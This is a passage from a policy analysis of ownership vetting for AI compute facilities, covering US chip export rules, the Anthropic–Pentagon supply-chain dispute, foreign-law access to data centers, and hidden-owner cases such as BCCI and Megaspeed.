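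The program also relies on pressure that a domestic regulator would lack. An operator in Malaysia that loses its approval will struggle to get more American chips, but an operator in Texas can buy them without an export license. Congress would therefore have to pass a law before anyone could impose similar duties in Texas.

### The headquarters test of the diffusion rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of chip controls, made the program depend much more on who the operator was. The rule split the authorization in two, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Companies could apply for a "universal" authorization if they and their parent companies were headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories. Most others could apply only for a "national"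 authorization, which covered a single country and limited how much computing power the company could install there. Companies from China and other embargoed countries could get neither.

Suppose a German company and a Brazilian company planned identical data centers in Brazil, with the same guards and software. The German company could build under its universal authorization, while the Brazilian one would need a national authorization with a cap. Under the universal authorization, the German company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies with that authorization had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

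Opponents of vetting see this as an example of what goes wrong when a rule judges a company's security by its origin. The test was also a poor measure of ownership. It covered parent companies but apparently not minority shareholders, so a Dublin company with four unrelated Chinese investors, each holding 20%, might have qualified as Irish.

Most companies were due to start complying with the test on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found in February that the rule was still in the regulations, so a later administration could revive it.

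No single rule replaced it, but according to Morgan Lewis, the administration has applied many of the same requirements country by country or deal by deal. For example, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chip exports to certain Middle Eastern countries. When it relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China, it required buyers to screen their own customers.

Commerce officials also drafted a broader system, which the trade publication Capacity described in *Washington* (March 2026). Under the draft, companies anywhere in the world would need American approval to buy AI chips. Purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a lighter review, and anyone building a larger cluster would need clearance before applying for a license. The conditions could include government visits to the data center. Capacity noted that officials could still change or drop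 the draft.

However, even a government that mainly regulates chips and their uses apparently still wants to know who a company's parent is. BIS guidance from May 2025 treats it as a red flag if an exporter can't find out whether a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips raises the same question about a data center's customers.

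### Does screening keep capital away?

Both the FCC and the NRC expected looser ownership rules to bring in more capital, and frontier compute involves much larger sums. The chips and buildings planned at Abilene would cost about $55 billion. If screening deterred enough investors to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, financing the campus would cost an extra $550 million a year.

Delay can be even more expensive. If $40 billion worth of chips lose their value evenly over five years, each idle month wastes about $670 million. A 120-day review, the statutory maximum at CFIUS, would waste roughly $2.7 billion. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the chips are installed and waiting. If the regulator reviewed the owners during construction, the delay might cost almost nothing.

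Domestic owners would bear some of the cost too. An American who builds a data center may want to sell it in a few years, and fewer people will bid if each buyer needs the government's approval. Investors who expect a lower sale price will pay less for their shares at the start.

These effects are hard to see in regulators' statistics. CFIUS counted ten abandoned deals in 2025, but that figure leaves out investors who never filed because of the trouble and expense. It also includes some deals that CFIUS had good reason to stop. A better measure would compare investment in industries that a screening law newly covers with investment in similar industries that it leaves out, before and after the change.

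Even a well-measured fall in foreign takeovers would not prove that a country had built fewer data centers. A domestic fund might buy the stake instead, or the foreign company might build on an empty site, a kind of investment CFIUS generally can't review. Researchers would learn more by studying the number of chips installed and the interest rate operators pay.

How much any effect matters also depends on how much of the money is foreign, which may not be clear from the names on a deal. The companies reported to be financing Abilene are American, but one of them, Blue Owl, manages money for other investors, some of whom may be foreign.

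Rules on security and chips can deter investment as well. Capacity wrote that the March draft would add a "new and unpredictable variable" to the industry's planning, although the conditions it described concerned purchases and facilities, not shareholders. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 1.9% that day and those of its rival AMD by 2.3%. A single day's share prices are weak evidence about data-center construction, but they suggest that regulating facilities has economic costs.

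Supporters of vetting can also reduce the cost a good deal. They can exempt small passive stakes, set a firm deadline and let frequent investors qualify in advance. With those features, I would expect the cost to be small for most deals and large for a few involving big foreign stakes in the operator itself, which are the ones a government would most want to examine. <br>

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

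The worry about favoritism and retaliation has a recent example. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the AI company Anthropic. The Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

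The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

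The Department relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the designation made under the first statute, a defense procurement law. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, penalized it without due process, and acted arbitrarily. The government set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged.

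Anthropic lost under the second statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority thought the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

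On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in November, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

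Groups that seldom agree supported Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

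### How close is this to a fitness decision?

The dispute was about contract terms, not Anthropic's ownership. But the Department had to judge whether a company would behave well in the future, as a fit-and-proper test requires. By the time Judge Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the only factor specific to Anthropic that it still cited was "trust." A regulator deciding whether an owner is fit would also have to rely on trust, and might work for an administration that the owner had criticized.

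Anthropic had passed a long security review, but this did not protect it when the Department later objected to restrictions that were already in place during the review. An operator that passed a fitness test could face a similar reversal if the law let officials reopen the question whenever they liked.

In the Anthropic dispute, however, the government was a customer rather than a licensing authority, and Judge Lin accepted that the Department of War may choose its own AI supplier. Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the court contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Department of War. An operator that was refused a compute license would have to switch off its machines for every customer, so a dishonest refusal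 could do far more damage.

Courts may also defer more to the military than to a licensing agency. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A compute regulator could not always point to such a conflict, though it would surely invoke national security.

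Supporters of vetting can fairly reply that the Pentagon didn't need an ownership test to do any of this. It used supply-chain security laws. Even if a compute license covered only security, an official with a grudge could still find fault with an operator's security plan instead of its shareholders.

A broad fitness test is open to abuse because an owner can't disprove a claim that it can't be trusted in the way it can disprove a technical claim. When the government first claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery, Anthropic could answer with evidence, and the government backed away from the claim. Written criteria, a hearing before the decision, and a regulator that has no contracts of its own with the operators would help. But two courts reached opposite results on closely related facts in the Anthropic dispute, so an owner could not count on judges to correct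 an abuse. This risk seems to me the best argument against a broad fitness test, and a reason to tie any such test to specific past conduct.

### Dangerous owners at home

Foreign-ownership limits also don't protect against a dangerous domestic owner. An American founder with most of the votes can order managers to ignore the security rules, and CFIUS has no jurisdiction when one American buys a company from another.

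Domestic companies also break the relevant laws. In July 2025, Cadence, a listed California company that makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to illegal exports to a Chinese military university. According to Morgan Lewis, the corporate penalty was $140 million, and the settlement was the first of its kind to rest on an exporter's "reason to know" of a violation, which includes awareness that a violation was highly probable. A cap on foreign shareholders would not have prevented those exports. The government punished Cadence under rules that apply to any exporter, whoever owns it.

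Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court the government usually reserves the supply-chain label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. The Department was willing to use it against an American company anyway, so being domestic does not guarantee that a government will regard a company as safe.

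Supporters of fit-and-proper tests can agree with all of this, because their test applies to domestic owners. If opponents of vetting object that foreign-ownership limits miss dishonest Americans, the obvious remedy is to vet Americans too, which would give officials more of the discretion that the Anthropic case makes worrying. To make both arguments consistently, opponents have to show that security duties would restrain a dishonest American owner without any vetting.

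Supporters of foreign-ownership limits can answer that the threat of punishment deters domestic owners more than it deters hostile states. Prosecutors can subpoena an American founder's messages, freeze the founder's assets and seek a prison sentence. They can rarely do any of that to a foreign official who orders the theft of a model from abroad. A government therefore has more reason to check a hostile state's stake in advance.

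## What an owner can do to a compute facility

A hostile state's stake is only worth checking in advance if it gives that state some power over the machines, and owning shares doesn't by itself give access to them. The security researcher Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China may want to steal model weights, training algorithms and know-how, or chips. An owner might also want customers' data or the power to interrupt a rival's work.

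None of this strictly requires ownership. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found neither data centers nor AI labs secure enough to stop a capable state from stealing weights. But an owner may already have the access that an outsider would have to break in to get, and may also decide how well the operator guards the facility.

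### Managers, staff and suppliers

An owner's greatest power is to replace the managers. Whoever holds most of the operator's votes can elect a board that dismisses the security chief and appoints one who will grant access. That could eventually expose everything in the building, including model weights and customer data. An owner would need control of the operator or its parent to do this, so buying the landlord would not be enough. A proxy agreement like those for defense contractors would block such a replacement. A lighter safeguard would be to require the regulator's consent before the operator replaces its heads of security.

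An owner who leaves the managers in place can still influence whom they hire and what they buy. A disloyal administrator could copy a customer's files, and a supplier could deliver equipment with a hidden flaw. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report drawing on 21 experts, lists tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation as a neglected threat. An owner would need influence over the operator to choose the people and equipment closest to the chips, but even a landlord may choose the building's cooling contractor.

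Background checks and independent inspection of new hardware would block much of this. WilmerHale advises developers to trace both the software and hardware in control systems, and to identify who ultimately owns or controls each vendor.

Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets. IAPS points out that they take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and a thief would struggle to move them unnoticed. Strict limits on outgoing data would therefore protect weights under any owner who can't tell the staff to lift those limits.

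### Confidential information and access to the building

An investor with a seat on the operator's board, an observer's seat, or contractual information rights can see budgets, security reports and plans for large customers. The investor could use these to learn when an AI company intends to start its next big training run, but not to obtain the resulting model. The operator can withhold customer-specific papers from the investor's director, and the regulator can make this a license condition.

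American developers already have to check some investment agreements for this risk. WilmerHale advises them to assess whether vendors, employees or investors could give certain countries access to data covered by the Justice Department's Data Security Program. But that program protects sensitive personal data and government-related data, so it wouldn't necessarily stop an investor from learning about a training run.

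A landlord can get near the machines without holding any voting rights in the operator. The risk is greatest in colocation centers, where several companies rent space and share power and cooling. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that technicians, many of them short-term contractors, constantly swap servers in these buildings. Someone with regular access could plant a device or substitute an altered part. Shah and Feldman put colocation at more than 90% of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A campus with one operator, like Abilene, doesn't house other companies' equipment, but its landlord can still get near the machines.

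Access to the halls could also expose the chips to theft or sabotage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some Nvidia chips are portable enough to smuggle, while others, such as Cerebras's WSE-3, are much harder to steal. The lease can prevent most of this risk by giving the operator sole control of the locks and cameras and requiring an escort for the landlord's staff. Some tenants prefer to leave. Australia's defense department decided to do so after Chinese investors bought into its landlord, Global Switch.

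### Money and capacity

Operators need new capital regularly because chips go out of date. A shareholder who has promised money, or a lender about to refinance the chips, can threaten to withhold it. Losing the money could halt an expansion or squeeze the security budget. It would not expose secrets directly, but a desperate operator may offer access in return for cash. The threat works only if the investor is an important source of the operator's money, whatever percentage of the shares it holds. Borrowing from several lenders and keeping a reserve for security costs would reduce the investor's leverage.

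A controlling owner can also order the operator to turn away a customer or give a rival priority. The customer keeps its secrets but may have nowhere else to train or run its models. A landlord can have the same effect by cutting the power or ending the lease. Brookings raises a similar concern that host countries could gain leverage over American AI companies that would find it too expensive to relocate.

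Customers can protect themselves with long contracts, notice periods and a second operator. A license could also forbid the operator from cutting off any customer who has not broken the rules.

### Three foreign investors at one facility

Foreign investors can be involved in a compute facility in different ways. One might own the building and lease it as an empty shell for the operator to fill. Another might own the operator, whose engineers have administrator accounts. A third might be a fund that holds 10% of the shares in an otherwise domestically owned operator, with no board seat, veto or special information rights.

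| What the investor might do | Landlord of the shell | Owner of the operator | Fund with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the operator's managers | No | Yes | Only with other shareholders |
| See confidential information | Little beyond the lease | Nearly all the operator's records | What other shareholders see |
| Enter the machine halls | If the lease allows it | Yes | No |
| Choose staff and suppliers | For the building only | Yes | No |
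| Withhold money | Could neglect repairs | Could underfund security | Could refuse to invest more |
| Deny capacity to a customer | By closing the building | Yes, one customer at a time | No |
| Obey its home government | By using its access to the building | By using its access to everything | With very little access to use |

The fund's influence depends on the other shareholders. If a founder has 60% of the votes, the fund can do little except complain or sell its shares. If nobody else has more than 3%, managers may listen to it carefully. For similar reasons, the OCC presumes that certain shareholders with 10% of the votes control a bank.

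### The study of 775 data-center projects

An operator's home government may also have legal power over the data centers it runs in other countries, because international law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own companies' conduct abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many data centers outside the United States this might affect.

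A 2024 search for data center projects in 193 countries found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 of them, with about $360 billion of reported investment. The search used an AI search tool, ordinary web searches and industry databases, followed by a manual review of every entry. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

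American companies operated 18% of the projects by number and 48% by investment value. Richardson and colleagues preferred the second figure because counting projects gives a small server room the same weight as a giant campus. Few projects had disclosed chip counts, so they used investment as a proxy for computing power. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects by number and 5% by value.

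The biggest gap in the data is that 36% of the investment had no identified operator. American companies' share was 48%, but it would be 84% if they also operated all of that investment. Many projects also had no reported value. Richardson and colleagues think they missed Chinese projects in particular, which would make the American share look too high. Their proxy also doesn't account for bulk discounts or differences in construction costs between countries. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the United States announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier data centers there.

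The paper also states that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value. That appears to be the sum of the American 48% and the Chinese 5%. The Chinese share includes Chinese companies' data centers in China, so the true foreign share in the sample is probably a little lower.

Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives the United States a possible legal claim over about 76% of the total. This figure is very rough, partly because Synergy was counting hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that mostly belong to cloud and internet companies.

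Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that a government's legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country. Still, a country that builds a "sovereign" data center and hires a foreign operator may have to share authority over it. A licensing regulator should therefore ask where the operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters, even if every owner is honest. The study offers no similar reason to worry about a fund with a 10% stake, because it classified operators by headquarters and did not measure minority shareholders' influence.

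### What American law can require of an operator

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a demand for emails stored in Ireland. *Initial legal assessment of the impact of the US CLOUD Act* (2019), by the EU data-protection bodies EDPB and EDPS, explains that the act settled the question by allowing American authorities to require a provider under U.S. jurisdiction to produce data that it stores abroad.

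Lawyers disagree about how far US orders for data reach abroad. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne advised Germany's interior ministry that control of the data matters more than its location, so an order can reach a German subsidiary's data if an American parent has ultimate control. According to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, they thought an order might reach even a purely European company if it did relevant business in the United States. They also doubted that a provider could always avoid the duty to hand over data by encrypting it so that the provider itself couldn't read it.

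*Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, by the law firm CMS, puts more weight on how government access is limited. The government needs a warrant to get the contents of a communication from a communications provider, and cloud companies offer technical protections. This is partly compatible with the Cologne scholars' view, since they mainly asked who can receive an order, while CMS asked what the government must do to get one. CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act* concludes that EU law permits data transfers under such orders only within very narrow limits, so an operator could face conflicting duties.

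An order of this kind might cover files that a customer stores at a compute facility, perhaps including model weights. Officials would need a separate power, such as sanctions, to shut the customer down.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies compel American providers to help collect foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each target. Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024. Critics feared that the new wording could cover landlords, and CyberScoop noted that data centers were the reported but undisclosed target of the change. If so, an owner who could enter the building but had no administrator account could still receive an order.

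Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but existing orders remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers have said that in March the surveillance court approved the current orders for a year. Congress had not decided whether to renew the law by early December, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) appeared. If it does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target from next spring, and American-owned operators will become less exposed even if their shareholders stay the same.

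### What Chinese law can require of an owner

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. Intelligence officers can also enter restricted premises and read files, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

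*Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, argues that the direction of ownership matters. A Chinese parent could tell a foreign subsidiary to cooperate, or replace its managers with Chinese citizens, whom the law also binds. A foreign company's subsidiary in China, however, can't normally give its parent orders. The firm relied on an English translation of the law and on international law, and did not try to interpret the statute as a Chinese lawyer would.

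Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, was alarmed by the law's open-ended duties. He pointed out that it punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work without defining obstruction, so a company can't be sure that it may safely refuse. Skeptics reply that the law sets no clear penalty for declining to help and may never have been meant to require active spying. In 2019 a Chinese vice foreign minister said that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad, according to the Financial Times. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei submitted a legal opinion to the FCC that its foreign subsidiaries fell outside the law's territorial reach.

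The law's exact wording may matter less than either side assumes. Carlsson (2025) argues in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's National China Centre, that the duty to help rests on the party-state's power and on custom, and that the law mostly confirmed existing practice. A Chinese parent company would find it hard to refuse a request even if its lawyers thought the law didn't apply. If she is right, a regulator should worry more about whether the parent can replace the operator's managers than about the geographical scope of one article.

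In 2026, China also introduced rules that could interfere more directly with a compute license. Morgan Lewis' *China's Counter-Sanctions Framework Raises More Questions for Multinational Companies* (2026) explains that Decree 834 restricts some supply-chain investigations, while Decree 835 targets the implementation or promotion of foreign measures. If an American license required a Chinese-owned operator to investigate its suppliers and cut off a Chinese customer, complying might expose the operator's parent to penalties in China. RT faced a similar conflict when it could not follow both Russian and British rules.

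A parent's promise to refuse such orders would be hard to rely on, since the parent might not be allowed to disclose them. It is safer to separate the parent from the facility, with encryption keys that only the customer holds, administrators who don't answer to the parent, and a board that the parent can't replace.

### Which stakes deserve vetting

Vetting is most justified for anyone who controls the operator, up to the ultimate parent and its home state. Minority investors deserve similar scrutiny if they get a board seat, a veto, confidential information or staff on site. Lenders do too if their contracts let them replace managers or take over the machines.

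The regulator should start its review of a landlord with the lease. If the landlord runs the power and cooling or sends its own staff into the machine halls, the regulator should vet the landlord too. If the landlord only owns the shell and can't enter without an escort, registering its owners and checking the lease should usually be enough, although the operator still needs protection against sudden eviction.

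A passive fund with 10% should have to disclose its stake and report any new rights, but it rarely needs a full review. The main exceptions are funds that vote with other large shareholders and funds that are the largest holder in a company with no other significant owner. These judgments rest mostly on what owners could do, since none of the works discussed here documents a shareholder using its stake to steal a frontier model.

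## Whether checks find hidden owners

A regulator can vet the wrong person even when it has correctly decided which stakes to vet. Someone who expects to fail an ownership test can pay a nominee, a person more likely to pass, to hold the shares. Nominees are legal in many countries, and some people use them only for privacy. But a nominee who tells the regulator that they are the real owner defeats the test.

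### BCCI's secret American bank

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. He ran it from London through companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and no regulator supervised the whole group. *The BCCI Affair*, a 1992 report by Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, describes the bank's ambitions in the United States.

Around the start of 1978, several of BCCI's Middle Eastern clients each bought just under 5% of Financial General Bankshares, a Washington company that owned banks in several states. Securities law would have required them to disclose stakes above 5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued, alleging that the buyers were acting together. They settled, and a group of investors then offered to buy the whole company.

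That purchase needed the Federal Reserve's approval. At a hearing in April 1981, the lead investors told Fed officials that they were wealthy men spending their own money. Their lawyer Clark Clifford, a former defense secretary, said that BCCI would have no role in the bank. The Fed also asked the CIA and other agencies about the investors and heard nothing against them. Virginia's banking commissioner objected to the deal, but the Fed approved it that August. The new owners renamed the company First American Bankshares and made Clifford its chairman.

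Several of the main shareholders were BCCI's nominees. BCCI lent them the money for their shares and took the shares as security. Under side agreements, they did not have to repay the loans with their own money. Some also signed blank transfer forms, so BCCI could move the shares at any time. The share register correctly named the legal owners, but BCCI bore the risk and had the power to replace them.

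Parts of the government learned about this years before the Fed could prove it. By 1985 the CIA had reported that BCCI controlled First American. It sent the report to the Treasury and the OCC, which did not supervise First American's parent company, but not to the Fed. In 1988 a BCCI banker told an undercover customs agent the same thing. When the Fed asked BCCI about loans to First American's shareholders, it received false assurances.

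The proof came from BCCI's own books. In an October 1990 report, its auditors, Price Waterhouse, described large loans secured by the American shares. Fed officials saw the evidence that December, after a tip from the Manhattan district attorney's office, and in March 1991 the Fed ordered BCCI to give up its shares. Regulators in several countries shut BCCI down in July, and the Fed proposed a $200 million fine later that month, almost ten years after it had approved the purchase.

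Kamal Adham, the leading investor and a former Saudi intelligence chief, pleaded guilty in 1992 and agreed to pay $105 million. Clifford and his law partner Robert Altman said that BCCI had deceived them too. A New York jury acquitted Altman, and Clifford never stood trial because of poor health.

In December 1991, Congress responded with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Foreign banks now need the Fed's approval to open any American office, and the Fed generally has to find that a home regulator supervises the applicant's worldwide business. The act also made foreign banks report loans secured by 25% or more of any class of an American bank's shares. BCCI would probably have lied on that form too, but if the lender is honest, its report can expose a shareholder who has lied.

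### Megaspeed's owners on paper

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it sent restricted chips on to China. The company denies this, and nobody has publicly proved it.

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. Singapore records cited in Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026) show that the Singapore company was renamed Megaspeed in March 2023 and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became managing director that month. She had been executive director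 of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road.

Megaspeed changed hands again eight months later, when a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, acquired all its shares. Alice Huang gave up the title of managing director. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that a Singapore citizen surnamed Tan had become a director of Swiftdata less than two weeks before he joined Megaspeed's board. The New York Times found documents that named him as Swiftdata's owner. It also reported that he was based in Shanghai and that Megaspeed's staff in Singapore never saw him.

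Reporters who followed the addresses learned little. In 2025 Swiftdata's address led to an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. When Liang visited Swiftdata's new address in November 2026, she found an interior design firm that had been there for more than four years and had never heard of the company. Many small companies use a service provider's address, so this proves little by itself, but it is much stranger for the parent of a company with billions of dollars in equipment.

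Researchers have found links to China further up the ownership chain, but these don't establish who owns Megaspeed now. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. A past state investor may have no power over a company today, or may have kept some through a private agreement.

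### The chips and the money

Malaysian trade records reviewed by The New York Times show nearly $2 billion of Nvidia technology going to Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in the year from June 2024. Most of it came from Inspur's California subsidiary, which could buy Nvidia's chips freely because it was American, even though its Chinese parent is on the Entity List. Liang notes that Bloomberg later put Megaspeed's total imports at $4.6 billion or more by November 2025. At Abilene's planned price of about $100,000 a chip, $4.6 billion would buy about 46,000 chips.

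Nobody has explained where the money came from. Megaspeed had little cash of its own, according to Thairath Online's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. During 2024 its assets grew from $33 million to almost $3 billion, and so did its liabilities, which means it owed almost as much as it owned. Its revenue that year was $294 million.

There could be an innocent reason, since cloud companies often borrow against customers' contracts and manufacturers sometimes sell on credit. Megaspeed's auditors also gave its accounts a clean opinion, but that means the accounts fairly present its finances, not that the registered shareholder is the real owner.

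According to The New York Times, the purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese company's subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance team investigated and concluded that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China." That conclusion matched the share register, which the team may have relied on.

### What investigators and Nvidia knew

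In September 2024 an official from BIS, the US export-control agency, visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Boxed servers worry inspectors because a buyer can show them to a visitor and then ship them elsewhere. People familiar with the visit told The New York Times that US officials later shared their concerns with Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian governments.

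*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, gives a different timeline. The ministry says that in February 2025 Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on June 24, 2025, when BIS made a voluntary check at the company with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police interviewed her and took her passport the same day.

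The ministry describes her as Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson at the time, and "one of the key controllers." On paper, she had stopped being managing director about 19 months earlier. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show she had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back.

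Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. It is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, all of whom have been outside the country since the investigation began. The ministry complains that the American server maker Supermicro gave its police only limited cooperation, and that US authorities gave little help despite repeated requests.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). In November 2026 it said that Alice Huang had left on August 30, 2025 and had played no role since (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026).

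Nvidia's position is harder to follow. In October 2025 it said its staff had visited that week and found no evidence of chip diversion at Megaspeed. *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, from Ben's Bites, summarizes a Bloomberg report from two months later that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centers. Nvidia now says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, yet in November 2026 it described the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year."

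### Jensen Huang's testimony

"Global Shell Games", a 2012 study, tested whether firms that set up companies check who their customers are. Its researchers posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, asking to form a shell company. Of the replies they received, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity documents. The study did not test ownership checks on compute operators, but it suggests that a regulator who relies on company formation firms to identify owners could miss some of them.

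The first session, on December 1, was a private interview of nearly 12 hours with members of two House committees. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) identifies them as Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on China. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times by the committees' count, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The New York Times' *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang’s testimony* (2026) singled out how little he claimed to know about Megaspeed. A Republican committee chair accused him of "willful blindness," according to Curi's *Willful blindness* (2026).

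Nvidia chief Jensen Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, which he blamed on a "very complicated" supply chain. He said that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. He said he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips.

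In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asks whether companies like Nvidia can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight." The weakness relevant to an ownership test is that Nvidia was judging a customer that wanted to buy billions of dollars' worth of its products. Nvidia also could not subpoena Swiftdata's bank. A licensing regulator could have that power and would have no sales to lose.

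### Where a fitness test might have caught it

Megaspeed never needed a compute license, so no regulator had to ask who owned it before it bought chips. If Singapore had applied a test like the one for American banks, it would have had several opportunities to ask who owned the company.

| Date | Event | What a regulator could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Huang Le Limited takes over from 7Road | Who paid, and did 7Road keep any rights? |
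| November 2023 | Swiftdata buys all the shares | How did Tan pay, and does Alice Huang still run the company? |
| During 2024 | Liabilities reach almost $3 billion | Who is owed the money, and what can they demand? |
| September 2024 | A US official finds boxed equipment | Does a count of the chips match the import records? |
| June 2025 | Alice Huang understates her role to police | Should the company keep its license? |

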